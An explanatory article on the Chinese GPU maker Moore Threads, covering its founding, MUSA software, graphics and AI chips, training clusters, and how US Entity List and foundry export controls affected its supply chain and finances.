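# Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker under US export controls

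## Founding, software and the first graphics cards, 2020–2023

Moore Threads (摩尔线程) is a Beijing company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs) for personal computers, servers and AI data centers. Zhang Jianzhong, who had run Nvidia's business in Greater China, founded it in 2020. In October 2023 the United States added it to the Entity List, so suppliers need a license to send it items covered by US export rules. Its shares have traded in Shanghai since December 2025.

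Graphics chip makers matter to AI policy because the same kind of chip trains and runs AI models. Nvidia, an American company, leads that market, and US export rules limit which of its products Chinese buyers can buy. How much those rules hold back Chinese AI depends partly on whether Chinese designers can supply a substitute. Jon Peddie Research says Moore Threads has a key role in China's effort to replace foreign semiconductors with local ones.

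### GPUs, number formats and CUDA

A computer's central processor works through a few streams of instructions very quickly, while a GPU has thousands of simpler cores that perform the same operation on many pieces of data at once. That suits drawing images, where each pixel needs much the same treatment, and neural networks, where most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI accelerator is a GPU or similar chip used in data centers for training or inference. Training sets a model's parameters from data and can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inference runs the finished model on new input.

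Makers advertise a chip's speed in TFLOPS, trillions of calculations per second. They can calculate this figure without running a program, by multiplying the number of cores by the clock speed and then by two, because a core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle. For the MTT S80, a gaming card that Moore Threads launched in 2022, the result is 4,096 cores × 1.8 billion cycles × 2, or about 14.7 TFLOPS. Speed also depends on the number format. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, FP16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take up less memory, and a chip with the right circuits can process more of them per second. AI work tolerates low precision well. Comparing two chips' TFLOPS therefore means little unless both figures refer to the same format.

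GPUs are useless without software to program them, and most AI code was first written for CUDA, the platform Nvidia introduced in 2006. Xu's *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance* puts the number of CUDA developers at roughly five million. A competitor with an equally fast chip would still start with almost no programs that run on it.

Moore Threads, like Nvidia, owns no chip factory. Its engineers decide what the chip should do, describe the logic in a hardware language, simulate it and turn it into a physical layout. A foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in mainland China, then makes the chips on silicon wafers, and other contractors package and test them and mount them on cards. This spares a young company the cost of a factory but leaves it dependent on the foundry and on outside suppliers of design software.

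### A company with two birthdays

The market regulator in Beijing's Haidian district issued Moore Threads' business license on 11 June 2020, and the company began operating in October after a period of preparation, according to *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the prospectus for its share sale. Some accounts, such as TechNode's, date the company to June, and many others to October.

Zhang joined Nvidia in April 2006 and left in September 2020 as a global vice president and general manager for Greater China, about three months after Moore Threads was registered. His wife, Liu Shanshan, held a 32.73% stake at registration and was officially recorded as chair and general manager. According to the prospectus, she never worked at the company, had no expertise in running a GPU business, and signed shareholder and board papers as Zhang decided. She transferred the whole stake to him without payment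 in November 2023, and by December he held both titles. Zhou Yuan, a co-founder who also left Nvidia in September 2020, had a similar arrangement with her sister.

Zhang came up through sales and management. After two years in a research laboratory, he was a product general manager at Hewlett-Packard's Chinese company and then ran global accounts for Dell in China. Others brought the GPU design experience. Zhang Yubo, a co-founder and no relation, was a GPU architect at Nvidia from 2013 to 2017 and then worked at Pony AI, a self-driving car company. Yang Shangshan, who heads software development, was a GPU architect at Nvidia from 2012 until October 2020. The fourth founder, Wang Dong, had been a sales director at Nvidia. Only two of the four people Moore Threads names as core technical staff had worked at Nvidia. The head of chip development, Ma Fengxiang, came from the Chinese chip companies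 Vimicro and Horizon Robotics. Early backers included Sequoia China, Tencent and ByteDance.

Companies founded by a rival's former employees often face lawsuits over patents or trade secrets. In October 2025 CITIC Securities, the underwriter of the share sale, stated that Moore Threads had no major litigation and no major ownership dispute over its core technology, in its letter recommending the listing, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市之发行保荐书* (2025). A month earlier the company's lawyers, Jingtian & Gongcheng, had reported no unresolved major case against the company, its Chinese subsidiaries, Zhang or the core technical staff in their *首次公开发行人民币普通股股票并在科创板上市的法律意见书* (2025).

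Both firms were working for Moore Threads, but both accepted legal liability for what they signed. The lawyers cautioned that China has no single national database of lawsuits and that they could give opinions only on mainland Chinese law. Their finding covers cases pending in 2025, not whether a competitor could bring one. Moore Threads lists hostile litigation by competitors among the risks to investors.

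### One chip for graphics and AI

Since its first chip in 2021, Moore Threads has pursued what it calls a "full-function GPU". By its definition, one chip must handle four kinds of work: AI calculation, graphics, physical simulation and scientific computing, and high-resolution video. It must also support the number formats those jobs need, from FP64 for science to 8-bit formats for AI. Nvidia's products follow the same general idea.

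Two other designs are narrower than the full-function GPU. A general-purpose computing GPU (GPGPU) keeps the programmable parallel cores but drops the parts that draw and display images. An application-specific chip (ASIC) is narrower still, with circuits designed for particular algorithms. CITIC Securities acknowledges that an ASIC does more work per unit of power but argues that a GPU is easier to program and can take on new tasks after manufacture. CITIC also predicts that robotics and simulated worlds, which combine AI with graphics, will favor the full-function GPU. It was selling Moore Threads' shares at the time, which is a reason to treat the prediction with caution.

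Supporting graphics and video as well as AI takes silicon area and engineering time. Chunxiao, the 2022 chip in the S80, has 256 texture units and 256 raster units for graphics, plus circuits for video. A designer of AI-only chips could use that space for tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. Chunxiao has 32 of them beside its 4,096 general cores. As a result, the S80's published peak speed is 14.7 TFLOPS in both FP32 and FP16, so a developer gains no peak speed by switching to the shorter format. The rate rises only with 8-bit integers, to 59 trillion operations per second.

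Graphics also needs software that an AI-only company doesn't have to write. Windows games mostly use Microsoft's DirectX, while other programs use OpenGL or Vulkan, and Moore Threads has to support all three in addition to its AI tools. This lets it sell one line of chips to gamers, design offices, cloud providers and AI laboratories. On the consumer side, desktop graphics products brought in only 76 million yuan from 2022 to mid-2025, compared with about 1 billion yuan for AI products.

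### Moving CUDA code to MUSA

MUSA is the company's counterpart to CUDA. It covers the chip architecture, instruction set, programming model, runtime libraries and drivers, and the same MUSA source code can run on different Moore Threads GPUs. A compiled CUDA program cannot run on these GPUs because it contains instructions for Nvidia's chips, so developers have to start from its source code to move it to MUSA.

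1. **Conversion.** MUSIFY, an automated porting tool, goes through the source and replaces CUDA functions with their MUSA equivalents. A command that reserves memory on an Nvidia GPU, for instance, becomes the MUSA command for the same job.
2. **Recompilation.** The MUSA compiler turns the converted source into instructions for a Moore Threads chip.
3. **Replacement libraries.** CUDA programs hand much of their heavy calculation to libraries that Nvidia has already tuned. Moore Threads had to write its own: muBLAS for matrix algebra, muDNN for neural-network operations and muFFT for Fourier transforms.
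4. **The PyTorch plug-in.** Many AI researchers never write CUDA at all. They describe a model in PyTorch, a programming framework that calls GPU code on their behalf. A plug-in directs those calls to MUSA, so the researcher selects a different device and leaves most of the model alone.

MUSIFY easily converts ordinary memory management, standard C++ calculations and calls to common library functions, because each has a clear equivalent. A model made of standard PyTorch operations may need very little work. Some of the most demanding routines are written in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, or designed around the exact size and timing of Nvidia's hardware. Programmers have to rewrite these by hand because they have no equivalent. MUSIFY also cannot convert a library distributed only in compiled form, because it needs the source code.

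Code that converts without errors may still run slowly. A routine tuned for Nvidia's memory and core layout can give the right answer on another chip but leave much of that chip idle until a programmer retunes it. Moore Threads promises migration at low cost in its prospectus, which is plausible for getting a standard program to run but much less plausible for getting specialized code to run as fast as the chip allows.

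At the company's first developer conference, in December 2025, Zhang called ecosystems the GPU industry's core moat and said that long-term value would come increasingly from software and developer adoption, as Xu reported. He also presented MUSA 5.0 and promised to release core components gradually as open source. *China's Moore Threads Courts Developers as it Takes Aim at Nvidia*, by the TMTPost reporter Zhang (2025), quotes him on the standard he had set: "From architecture to software, we must measure ourselves against the world's best." He told developers he hoped that "you no longer need to wait for advanced foreign products", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Nvidia Billionaire Unveils New AI Chips After China IPO Debut* (2025).

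At the same conference he promoted MUSA's compatibility with mainstream GPU software and urged developers to write native MUSA applications. These aims conflict. Compatibility is the quickest way to acquire programs, but it forces Moore Threads to follow each change Nvidia makes to CUDA, and developers who can convert their code easily have little reason to stop writing for CUDA first. Native applications would end that dependence, but they need developers who already have a reason to prefer the platform. One of the company's partners told Xu that Chinese GPUs were still one to two generations behind the leading products in performance and software maturity, but were already good value for many inference jobs.

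### The first cards and the S80's drivers

Moore Threads announced its first two cards in March 2022, the MTT S60 for desktop computers and the MTT S2000 for servers. Both used the company's first chip, Sudi. The S80 and the S3000 followed that autumn with the second chip, Chunxiao, which has 22 billion transistors. Mujtaba's *Moore Threads Launches Chunxiao GPU* reports the company's claim that Chunxiao reaches up to three times Sudi's speed in basic 3D drawing and four times its speed in AI work.

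| Card | Intended use | Cores | Peak FP32 at launch | Peak FP32 in the 2025 prospectus | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT S60 | Desktop | 2,048 | 6 TFLOPS | – | 8 GB |
| MTT S2000 | Server | 4,096 | 12 TFLOPS | 10.4 TFLOPS | 32 GB |
| MTT S80 | Gaming | 4,096 | 14.4 TFLOPS | 14.7 TFLOPS | 16 GB |
| MTT S3000 | Server | 4,096 | 15.2 TFLOPS | 15.5 TFLOPS | 32 GB |

The S80 went on limited sale in November 2022. Moore Threads' product page, *MTT S80*, lists 4,096 cores at 1.8 GHz, 14.4 TFLOPS in FP32, 16 GB of GDDR6 memory with a bandwidth of 448 GB per second, and a power draw of 255 watts. The S80 was the first graphics card with a PCIe 5.0 connection, then the newest link between card and computer. The design was Chinese, but some of the parts were foreign. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Moore Threads MTT S80 M2008 Graphics Card* identifies Samsung as the memory supplier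 and Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, an American company, as the supplier of the power stages.

In its prospectus, Moore Threads compares the S80's single-precision (FP32) computing speed with that of Nvidia's RTX 3060, a popular mid-range gaming card. A game's frame rate depends on much more than computing speed, most of all on the driver, the software that lets the game use the chip.

A Windows game sends DirectX commands to the driver, which translates them into the GPU's own instructions, decides in what order to run them and arranges the data in memory. If the driver handles a command badly, GPU cores sit idle. If it lacks a feature the game needs, the game may show errors or fail to start. Nvidia has had decades to find and fix these problems one game at a time. Moore Threads started with a new chip, a new driver and a back catalog of games whose developers had never tested them on its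 hardware.

Memory bandwidth can keep software from reaching the S80's peak speed. At 448 GB per second, the card can fetch about 112 billion FP32 numbers each second, while its cores can do more than 14 trillion calculations. To keep the cores busy, a program has to perform roughly 130 calculations on every number it fetches. Good software gets closer to that ratio by reusing data already on the chip. Software that keeps fetching the same data runs far below the card's peak speed.

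The best evidence that this happened to the S80 comes from Moore Threads, which reports that it issued 24 driver versions in two years, that these raised the card's performance several times over, and that nearly a thousand games and applications came to work with it. The chip itself did not change, so if new drivers made the card four times faster, for example, the original drivers had delivered at most a quarter of what it could do. "Several times" is a loose claim from an interested party, but a company gains little by exaggerating how badly its product ran at launch. A buyer in 2022 could not have learned of this shortfall from the TFLOPS figure.

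Moore Threads had to rely on driver work to sustain its product line for a long time. The S80 was three years old by December 2025, when Zhang presented the company's next graphics chip, Lushan, which was still at the planning stage.

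## The Entity List and the supply of chips, from October 2023

On 17 October 2023, eleven months after Moore Threads began selling the S80, the United States moved to cut it off from the world's most advanced foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, put 13 Chinese companies on the Entity List. Most belonged to Moore Threads or to Biren, a rival GPU designer in Shanghai.

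### The October 2023 listing

*Entity List Additions* (2023), the official notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives one reason for listing all 13 companies. They develop advanced computing chips, which can provide AI for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. BIS listed Moore Threads for designing such chips and did not accuse it of supplying the Chinese military or breaking any rule.

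Three of the 13 listed entities are Moore Threads companies, in Beijing, Chengdu and Shanghai, and seven carry Biren's name. Two more, Light Cloud in Hangzhou and Superburning Semiconductor in Nanjing, match investments in Moore Threads' audited accounts, which the company valued at 13.5 million and 17 million yuan at the end of 2023. The last is Suzhou Xinyan Holdings.

For all 13, BIS reviews suppliers' license applications under a presumption of denial. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds companies to the list by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so one department can keep a company listed. Goods already on their way to port on 17 October had a grace period and could still be exported if they left before 16 November. The grace period did not cover goods that Moore Threads had paid for but suppliers had not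 yet shipped.

### How the rule reaches a foundry in Taiwan

An ordinary Entity List entry mainly restricts American goods and foreign goods with substantial American content. A chip made in Taiwan from a Chinese design may be neither. BIS therefore gave all 13 companies a "footnote 4" designation, which brings in the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends US jurisdiction to items made abroad with certain American technology when a footnote 4 company is buying them or will use them. For a Moore Threads GPU it works as follows:

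1. Moore Threads finishes a chip layout in Beijing and sends the files to a foundry in Taiwan. No American product has changed hands.
2. The foundry makes the wafers on production lines that include American machines, or machines built with American technology. That satisfies the part of the rule about how the item was made. As Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU-Maker Moore Threads Preps New GPUs Despite Ban* points out, virtually all chips from TSMC and other foundries meet this condition.
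3. The buyer is on the list with footnote 4. That satisfies the part about the customer, and the wafers now fall under US export rules although they have never been in the United States.
4. The foundry must apply to BIS for a license before it ships them, and BIS will presumably refuse.

A foundry that ships without a license risks US penalties and the loss of the American machines, software and spare parts it needs to serve its other customers. The US government can apply the rule without the Taiwanese government's consent. The rule also formally covers SMIC, which uses American machines, but BIS has much less leverage over a Chinese foundry working for Chinese customers.

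TSMC had a record of complying with US export controls. According to The Korea Times (2023), it stopped taking orders from Huawei's chip unit after Huawei was added to the Entity List in 2019, and it suspended services to Biren in 2022, a year before Biren was listed.

### Later rules on foundries, memory and rented chips

The listing left one obvious way around it, which was for an unlisted company to place the order. Later rules narrowed that route by controlling types of chip as well as named buyers. In November 2024 TSMC stopped making chips for Chinese AI customers on its 7-nanometer and more advanced processes, under Commerce Department directives, according to TechNode's *Chinese GPU unicorn Moore Threads files for IPO in China* (2024). (A process is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.)

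The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security added more companies to the Entity List and issued a companion rule that widened the foreign direct product controls. The package also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to most large AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. Moore Threads already needed a license for Korean memory made with American tools, so the change mainly made it harder for the company to buy through an unlisted Chinese company.

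In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security required foundries making chips at 16 nanometers or below to presume that a design was a restricted AI chip unless it met certain conditions. For instance, the designer could be on an approved list, or an approved packaging company could check the number of transistors in the finished chip.

BIS issued a broader rule on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) describes stricter requirements for foundries and packaging companies, and worldwide licensing for some transactions in advanced chips from designers BIS has not approved. Foundries can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to judge how powerful a chip is, and TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese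 designers*, 2026). The rule could also hurt chips for smartphones, televisions and cars because it covers 16- and 14-nanometer processes, which are about a decade old.

The same rule covers remote access. Chinese companies were not allowed to import some Nvidia chips but could legally rent them in data centers abroad. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips that go into data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million contract for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Radar Digital (*TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million*, 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double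 to a year or more if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

### Write-offs, job cuts and advance payments

The clearest direct cost of the listing appears in Moore Threads' audited accounts. In 2023 the company wrote off 45.3 million yuan of advance payments, including money it had paid overseas semiconductor suppliers before 17 October for goods they could no longer deliver. It also wrote off 3.9 million yuan of production equipment at a supplier's site that had become unusable because of the listing. Moore Threads attributes both write-offs to the listing, though they are small compared with its loss of 1.7 billion yuan that year.

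In a letter to staff that Chinese media published in November 2023, Zhang wrote that there was no "darkest hour" for Chinese GPUs and announced job cuts. The cuts appear modest in the company's accounts. Severance costs rose from 0.7 million yuan in 2022 to 19.8 million in 2023, but total spending on pay and benefits still grew that year and fell by less than 5% in 2024. Severance was higher in the first half of 2025, at 27 million yuan, than in all of 2023, so the Entity List is not the only reason people have lost their jobs there. Research spending was just over 1.3 billion yuan in both 2023 and 2024.

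Finding new suppliers cost Moore Threads far more. At the end of 2022, two companies coded R1 and K held over half of its prepayments. A year later, it was writing off advances to suppliers including both, and none of the five largest recipients from 2022 were still in the top five. The largest was now a company coded S2, from which Moore Threads had bought nothing in 2022.

| Million yuan, unless a percentage | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
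|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepayments at end of period | 48 | 76 | 567 | 1,135 |
| Prepayments to Supplier S2 | 0 | 62 | 471 | 803 |
| Purchases from Supplier S2 | 0 | 17 | 346 | 44 |
| Inventory at end of period | 251 | 275 | 647 | 512 |
| Top five suppliers' share of purchases | 58.0% | 48.0% | 62.6% | 52.7% |
| Related parties' share of purchases | 1.2% | 6.6% | 36.4% | 27.5% |

In Moore Threads' listing papers, CITIC Securities attributes the rise in prepayments to a growing business and to changes in conditions inside and outside the company, which led it to order early and pay part of the price in advance. Growth explains some of the rise, but prepayments rose more than sevenfold in 2024 while revenue rose about 3.5 times. Prepayments doubled again in the first half of 2025 while inventory fell, so the company was paying for goods faster than they arrived. By June, its advances to S2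 were more than twice what it had bought from S2 in all of 2024.

Another supplier, E, held 77.6 million yuan in prepayments from Moore Threads at the end of 2024 and almost exactly the same amount six months later. By then, 78.3 million yuan of the company's prepayments to all suppliers was more than a year old, and E probably held most of it. At the end of 2024, Moore Threads was also waiting for E to refund a further 47.6 million yuan. That claim was no longer on its books by June 2025.

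Buying in advance ties up cash. In the first half of 2025 the company lost 271 million yuan, but its operations used 1.164 billion yuan in cash. The increase in prepayments equals nearly two-thirds of the difference. In the first quarter of 2026, operating cash outflow reached 1.49 billion yuan, about double that of a year earlier, according to the company's quarterly report (Moore Threads, 2026). This is consistent with continued buying in advance, but late payments from customers would also increase the outflow.

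Moore Threads buys from five related parties on terms that outsiders cannot easily check. A close relative of a director, supervisor or senior manager controls each supplier, and the accounts identify them only by the codes S2, W, Y, S1 and D. S2 alone accounted for 73% of related-party purchases in 2024. Moore Threads reports that it and these suppliers agree prices with reference to the market. The arrangement could be innocent, since a listed company that needs scarce parts may prefer a supplier it trusts. But by mid-2025, about 71% of the company's prepayments were with a single unnamed business controlled by an insider's relative.

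### Who makes the chips

Moore Threads says the listing limits its purchases of American materials, and of design tools and licensed technology that contain American know-how. It also told investors that it had adjusted its supply chain and that changing suppliers might add costs. Its financial accounts are consistent with a shortage of outside technology. It recorded 23 million yuan of new technology licenses as assets in 2022 and none from 2023 to mid-2025, although it could have paid for others as ordinary expenses.

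The most specific evidence about the chips made before the listing comes from journalists and teardowns. Tom's Hardware's report on the listing treated TSMC as the foundry Moore Threads was about to lose and SMIC as the only realistic replacement, but this was a reporter's interpretation and forecast. The TechInsights teardown of the S80 identified Samsung memory on the card, which is firmer evidence because engineers examined the part. A company with a footnote 4 listing could not expect a license to buy more of this memory.

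Moore Threads kept receiving chips after October 2023. It bought about 1.3 billion yuan of goods and services in 2024, up from roughly 690 million in 2023, based on its related-party purchases and their share of the total. Old stock cannot account for purchases on that scale. At the end of 2024 the company also owed 41 million yuan for contract manufacturing and storage, up from 6 million a year earlier.

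The foundry that makes the S5000, the AI accelerator in Moore Threads' newer clusters, is unknown, as are the chip's manufacturing process and memory supplier. SMIC is the most likely foundry, because few others in China could make a large, advanced chip and foreign foundries would need a license. Information about supplier S2 does not identify the foundry. A relative of a Moore Threads manager controls S2, so it cannot be TSMC, Samsung or SMIC. It could be a trading company or a design-services firm that places orders with a foundry, but the accounts describe its sales only as "goods and services".

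Biren has been more open than Moore Threads about its suppliers. It told the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald that domestic suppliers now handle its manufacturing and packaging, Yicai Global reported in November 2026. Moore Threads may also have moved to domestic suppliers, but Biren's statement is not evidence that it did.

### How many AI chips China can make

A chip designer's output depends on how many wafers a foundry will sell it, the yield (the share of chips on each wafer that work), and the supply of memory. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 90 chips of 600 square millimeters each. At a yield of 30%, a thousand wafers give 27,000 working chips, and at 60% they give 54,000. If the designer can get memory for only 20,000 chips, its output is limited to 20,000 at either yield. Production can therefore stay flat after a foundry expands or improves its yield,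 until memory supply catches up.

Foundry capacity was already a concern in 2023, when Tom's Hardware doubted whether SMIC could make enough GPUs on its 7-nanometer-class process while also serving Huawei. Wafers that go to Huawei are unavailable to Moore Threads, Biren and others. How fast the total supply can grow depends largely on US policy on chipmaking machines. In testimony to Congress, Chris McGuire (2025), a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that advanced Chinese factories still had access to essential tools, components and servicing from US allies. He called for restrictions covering the whole country, arguing that rules aimed at particular companies could not keep up.

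Public estimates of output mostly concern Huawei, the largest Chinese AI chip designer. Jeffrey Kessler, as head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but he did not publish the calculation. Such counts also depend on whether a chip means a package or a piece of silicon, because Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two pieces in one package. In December 2025 McGuire tried to avoid this problem by comparing total computing power. He multiplied generous estimates of Huawei's production by the speed of each chip, and estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027, as Nvidia's chips improved faster.

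Both estimates are a year or more old, and both come from people who support the controls. But the gap McGuire estimated is so wide that Huawei could make several times as many chips as he assumed and still be far behind. Peak speed also leaves out software and the connections between chips, where Nvidia has an advantage too. Moore Threads is a much smaller supplier than Huawei, so it adds little to the Chinese total.

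China's supply of computing power is larger than its own production because restricted Nvidia chips still enter the country. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that these chips total more than 1.5 gigawatts (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). If each chip uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, that is about a million chips, or five times Kessler's upper limit for Huawei's output in 2025. The comparison is rough because the Nvidia chips arrived over more than one year.

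### Arguments over the controls

McGuire argues that controls limit both the number of AI chips China can make and how good they are. Moore Threads' experience supports a version of this argument, since the company lost suppliers and deposits and now pays for its chips far in advance. Moonshot's expected delay also supports it, because a lab that could replace its overseas Nvidia chips with domestic ones would have no reason to expect a delay. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because Moore Threads roughly doubled its purchases in the year after the listing, and nobody can observe what it would have built with continued access to TSMC.

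In May 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure that had cost Nvidia much of its Chinese market share and spurred local competitors. He was defending his own sales, but Chinese suppliers have in fact gained customers. By July 2026 Moore Threads and another chip designer, Hygon, were racing to fill the gap left by the controls (Cao, 2026, *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges*). They may miss some of that demand, because China's technology giants are pursuing their own custom AI chips in place of general-purpose GPUs (Cao, 2026, *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*).

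McGuire and Huang can both be right, because they are largely talking about different controls. Restrictions on Nvidia's sales push Chinese buyers toward Moore Threads, while restrictions on foundries and memory limit what Moore Threads can deliver. The November 2026 rule did both by taking away rented Nvidia chips and tightening the rules for foundries. Shares in Moore Threads, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX all fell after the announcement, Yicai Global reported. This suggests investors did not expect the rule mainly to bring these companies customers, though share prices move for many reasons. An analyst quoted in the same article worried that companies with plenty of orders might not know when they could get manufacturing capacity, or how much.

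Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before October 2023. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Moore Threads was founded in 2020, three years before it was added to the Entity List. In the papers for the company's stock market listing, CITIC Securities credits the shift to Chinese GPUs to both foreign restrictions and China's own data-security needs, without saying how much each contributed.

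On the supply side, the effects of US controls can be partly separated from those of Chinese industrial policy, because the controls stopped overseas suppliers from delivering goods that Moore Threads had already paid for. The effects on demand are much harder to separate. A state-backed data center may buy Moore Threads chips because it cannot get Nvidia's, because officials prefer a Chinese supplier, or because its operators fear the next round of US rules. US policy has also strengthened Beijing's resolve, because Huawei's loss of TSMC as a supplier showed Chinese officials and companies the risk of depending on a foreign foundry.

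## AI chips and training clusters, December 2023 to December 2026

In December 2023, two months after the Entity List decision, Moore Threads launched the MTT S4000, a server card for training and running large language models. It also began offering the card in ready-made clusters of 1,000, called KUAE, with Lenovo among its partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest Chinese competitor unveils cutting-edge new AI GPUs*.

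The S4000 has 48 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 768 GB per second. Wccftech's *Moore Threads Unveils MTT S4000 GPU* gives its peak speed as 100 TFLOPS in FP16. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, reaches 989 TFLOPS in the same format and has more than four times the memory bandwidth. On paper, a cluster of 1,000 S4000s had about the computing power of 100 H100s. At 450 watts each, the S4000s could draw 450 kilowatts, compared with about 70 kilowatts for the H100s.

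### Why a maker of weaker chips sells clusters

Developers can divide the training of a large model among many chips by giving each chip different training examples, a slice of each large table of numbers, or a few of the model's layers. A buyer who cannot get fast chips can therefore use a larger number of slow ones. But the chips have to exchange results at every step, and a larger group spends more of its time waiting for data or for its slowest chip.

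Much of the work of making a cluster run well is in software and networking. By selling the whole system, Moore Threads can tune these parts itself, so customers don't have to do it on an unfamiliar platform. The company still relied on American hardware. The server for the S4000 clusters combines eight of the cards with two Intel processors and Nvidia ConnectX-7 network cards, according to the specifications in its *MCCX D800 X1*.

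Scaling efficiency is the share of its ideal speed that a cluster keeps as it grows. If 100 chips process 1 million tokens (word fragments) per second, 1,000 chips would ideally process 10 million. If they process 9.1 million, the scaling efficiency is 91%, the figure Moore Threads' *MTT S4000* gives for a thousand-card cluster. A comparison that starts at 100 chips leaves out any losses within the first 100.

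Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a cluster's theoretical peak speed that goes into training the model. The rest is lost to waiting, moving data or other overhead. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so engineers can work out the useful calculations per second from the model's size and the number of tokens processed per second. They then divide the result by the number of chips times each chip's peak speed.

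A slow chip can have a high MFU. An S4000 at 60% MFU would do 60 TFLOPS of useful work, while an H100 at 40% would do almost 400. Slow chips can have an advantage on this measure because memory and networks can keep up with them more easily.

In December 2025 Moore Threads published results for a KUAE cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 60% for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and 40% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. Scaling efficiency was 95%, and the cluster spent more than 90% of its running time on productive training. Productive time matters because one faulty chip can halt a whole run. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every four and a half hours.

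The 60% MFU is high compared with the 38% to 43% Meta reported when it trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 H100s. Moore Threads' result is for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is easier to divide among chips, and the company does not say which number format it used. If the cluster trained partly in FP8 but the company divided by the cluster's lower FP16 peak, the reported MFU would be too high.

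### The S5000 and FP8

Moore Threads' newer clusters use the MTT S5000 chip. By August 2026 the company was selling it in volume, with deployments in Beijing, Wuxi and Hangzhou, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). A server holds eight S5000s, joined by the company's MTLink connections.

Basic specifications for the S5000 are hard to find. Moore Threads' product page, *MTT S5000*, lists support for every number format from FP8 to FP64 but doesn't give the chip's memory size, memory bandwidth, chip-to-chip link speed or peak speed in any format. For the S4000, the company publishes all of these except the peak speeds.

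Moore Threads' S5000 appears to deliver 500 TFLOPS per chip. The best evidence is a revenue calculation in the company's *MTT S5000 Prefill-as-a-Service 技术白皮书* (2026), a white paper for companies that run AI models. It estimates that an eight-chip server could earn 646,000 yuan a month, or 161,500 yuan per PFLOPS (1,000 TFLOPS), which implies 4 PFLOPS per server.

The white paper does not specify the number format for the S5000's 500 TFLOPS. Chips with FP8 circuits usually run about twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, so the S5000 could reach 500 TFLOPS in FP16 and 1,000 in FP8, or 250 in FP16 and 500 in FP8. The S4000's peak speed also depends on the format. It is 25 TFLOPS in FP32, 50 in TF32 (a shortened form of FP32 for AI), 100 in FP16 and 200 trillion operations per second with 8-bit integers. Nvidia can also double an advertised speed by assuming that half the numbers in a calculation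 are zeros the chip can skip. "Dense" figures, such as the H100's 989 TFLOPS, do not include this doubling.

FP8 support is one of the S5000's main improvements over the S4000, which lacks it. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 GB in FP8, compared with 1,342 GB in FP16.

Moore Threads says FP8 speeds up training by more than 30%. The speed does not double because some steps need more precise formats and chips still spend time waiting for one another. If FP8 doubled the speed of the steps that used it and left the rest unchanged, a 30% gain would mean those steps had previously taken about 46% of the training time.

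### Comparisons with unnamed Nvidia chips

Moore Threads compares the S5000 with "leading international flagship products" without naming them. The footnotes on its product page give the specifications of three baselines, which match three Nvidia chips:

| Baseline | FP16 speed | Memory bandwidth | Matching Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 TFLOPS | 3.35 TB/s | H100 |
| 2 | 148 TFLOPS | 4.0 TB/s | H20 |
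| 3 | 312 TFLOPS | 2.0 TB/s | A100 |

"Flagship" overstates the standing of two of the three chips. The A100 dates from 2020, and Nvidia designed the H20 for China with reduced speed to comply with US export rules. The H20 has 15% of the H100's FP16 speed but more memory bandwidth. None of the three belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's.

The specifications and the order of the footnotes suggest which baseline belongs to which claim, though none of these matches is certain:

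| Moore Threads' claim for the S5000 | Likely baseline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over 74% of flagship performance in core training tasks | H100 | Fits the estimated speed of 500 TFLOPS in FP16 |
| Faster in fine-tuning models that handle images and text | Unclear | Beating an H100 would take about twice its utilization |
| 2.5 times the speed in processing long prompts | H20, possibly A100 | The S5000 is too slow to beat an H100 by this much |
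| 64–79% of flagship performance in generating video | H100 | The S5000 should beat the slower chips at work that needs many calculations |
| 1.7 times the speed in a molecular simulation and 8.1 times in a drug-docking program | A100 | Order of the footnotes only |

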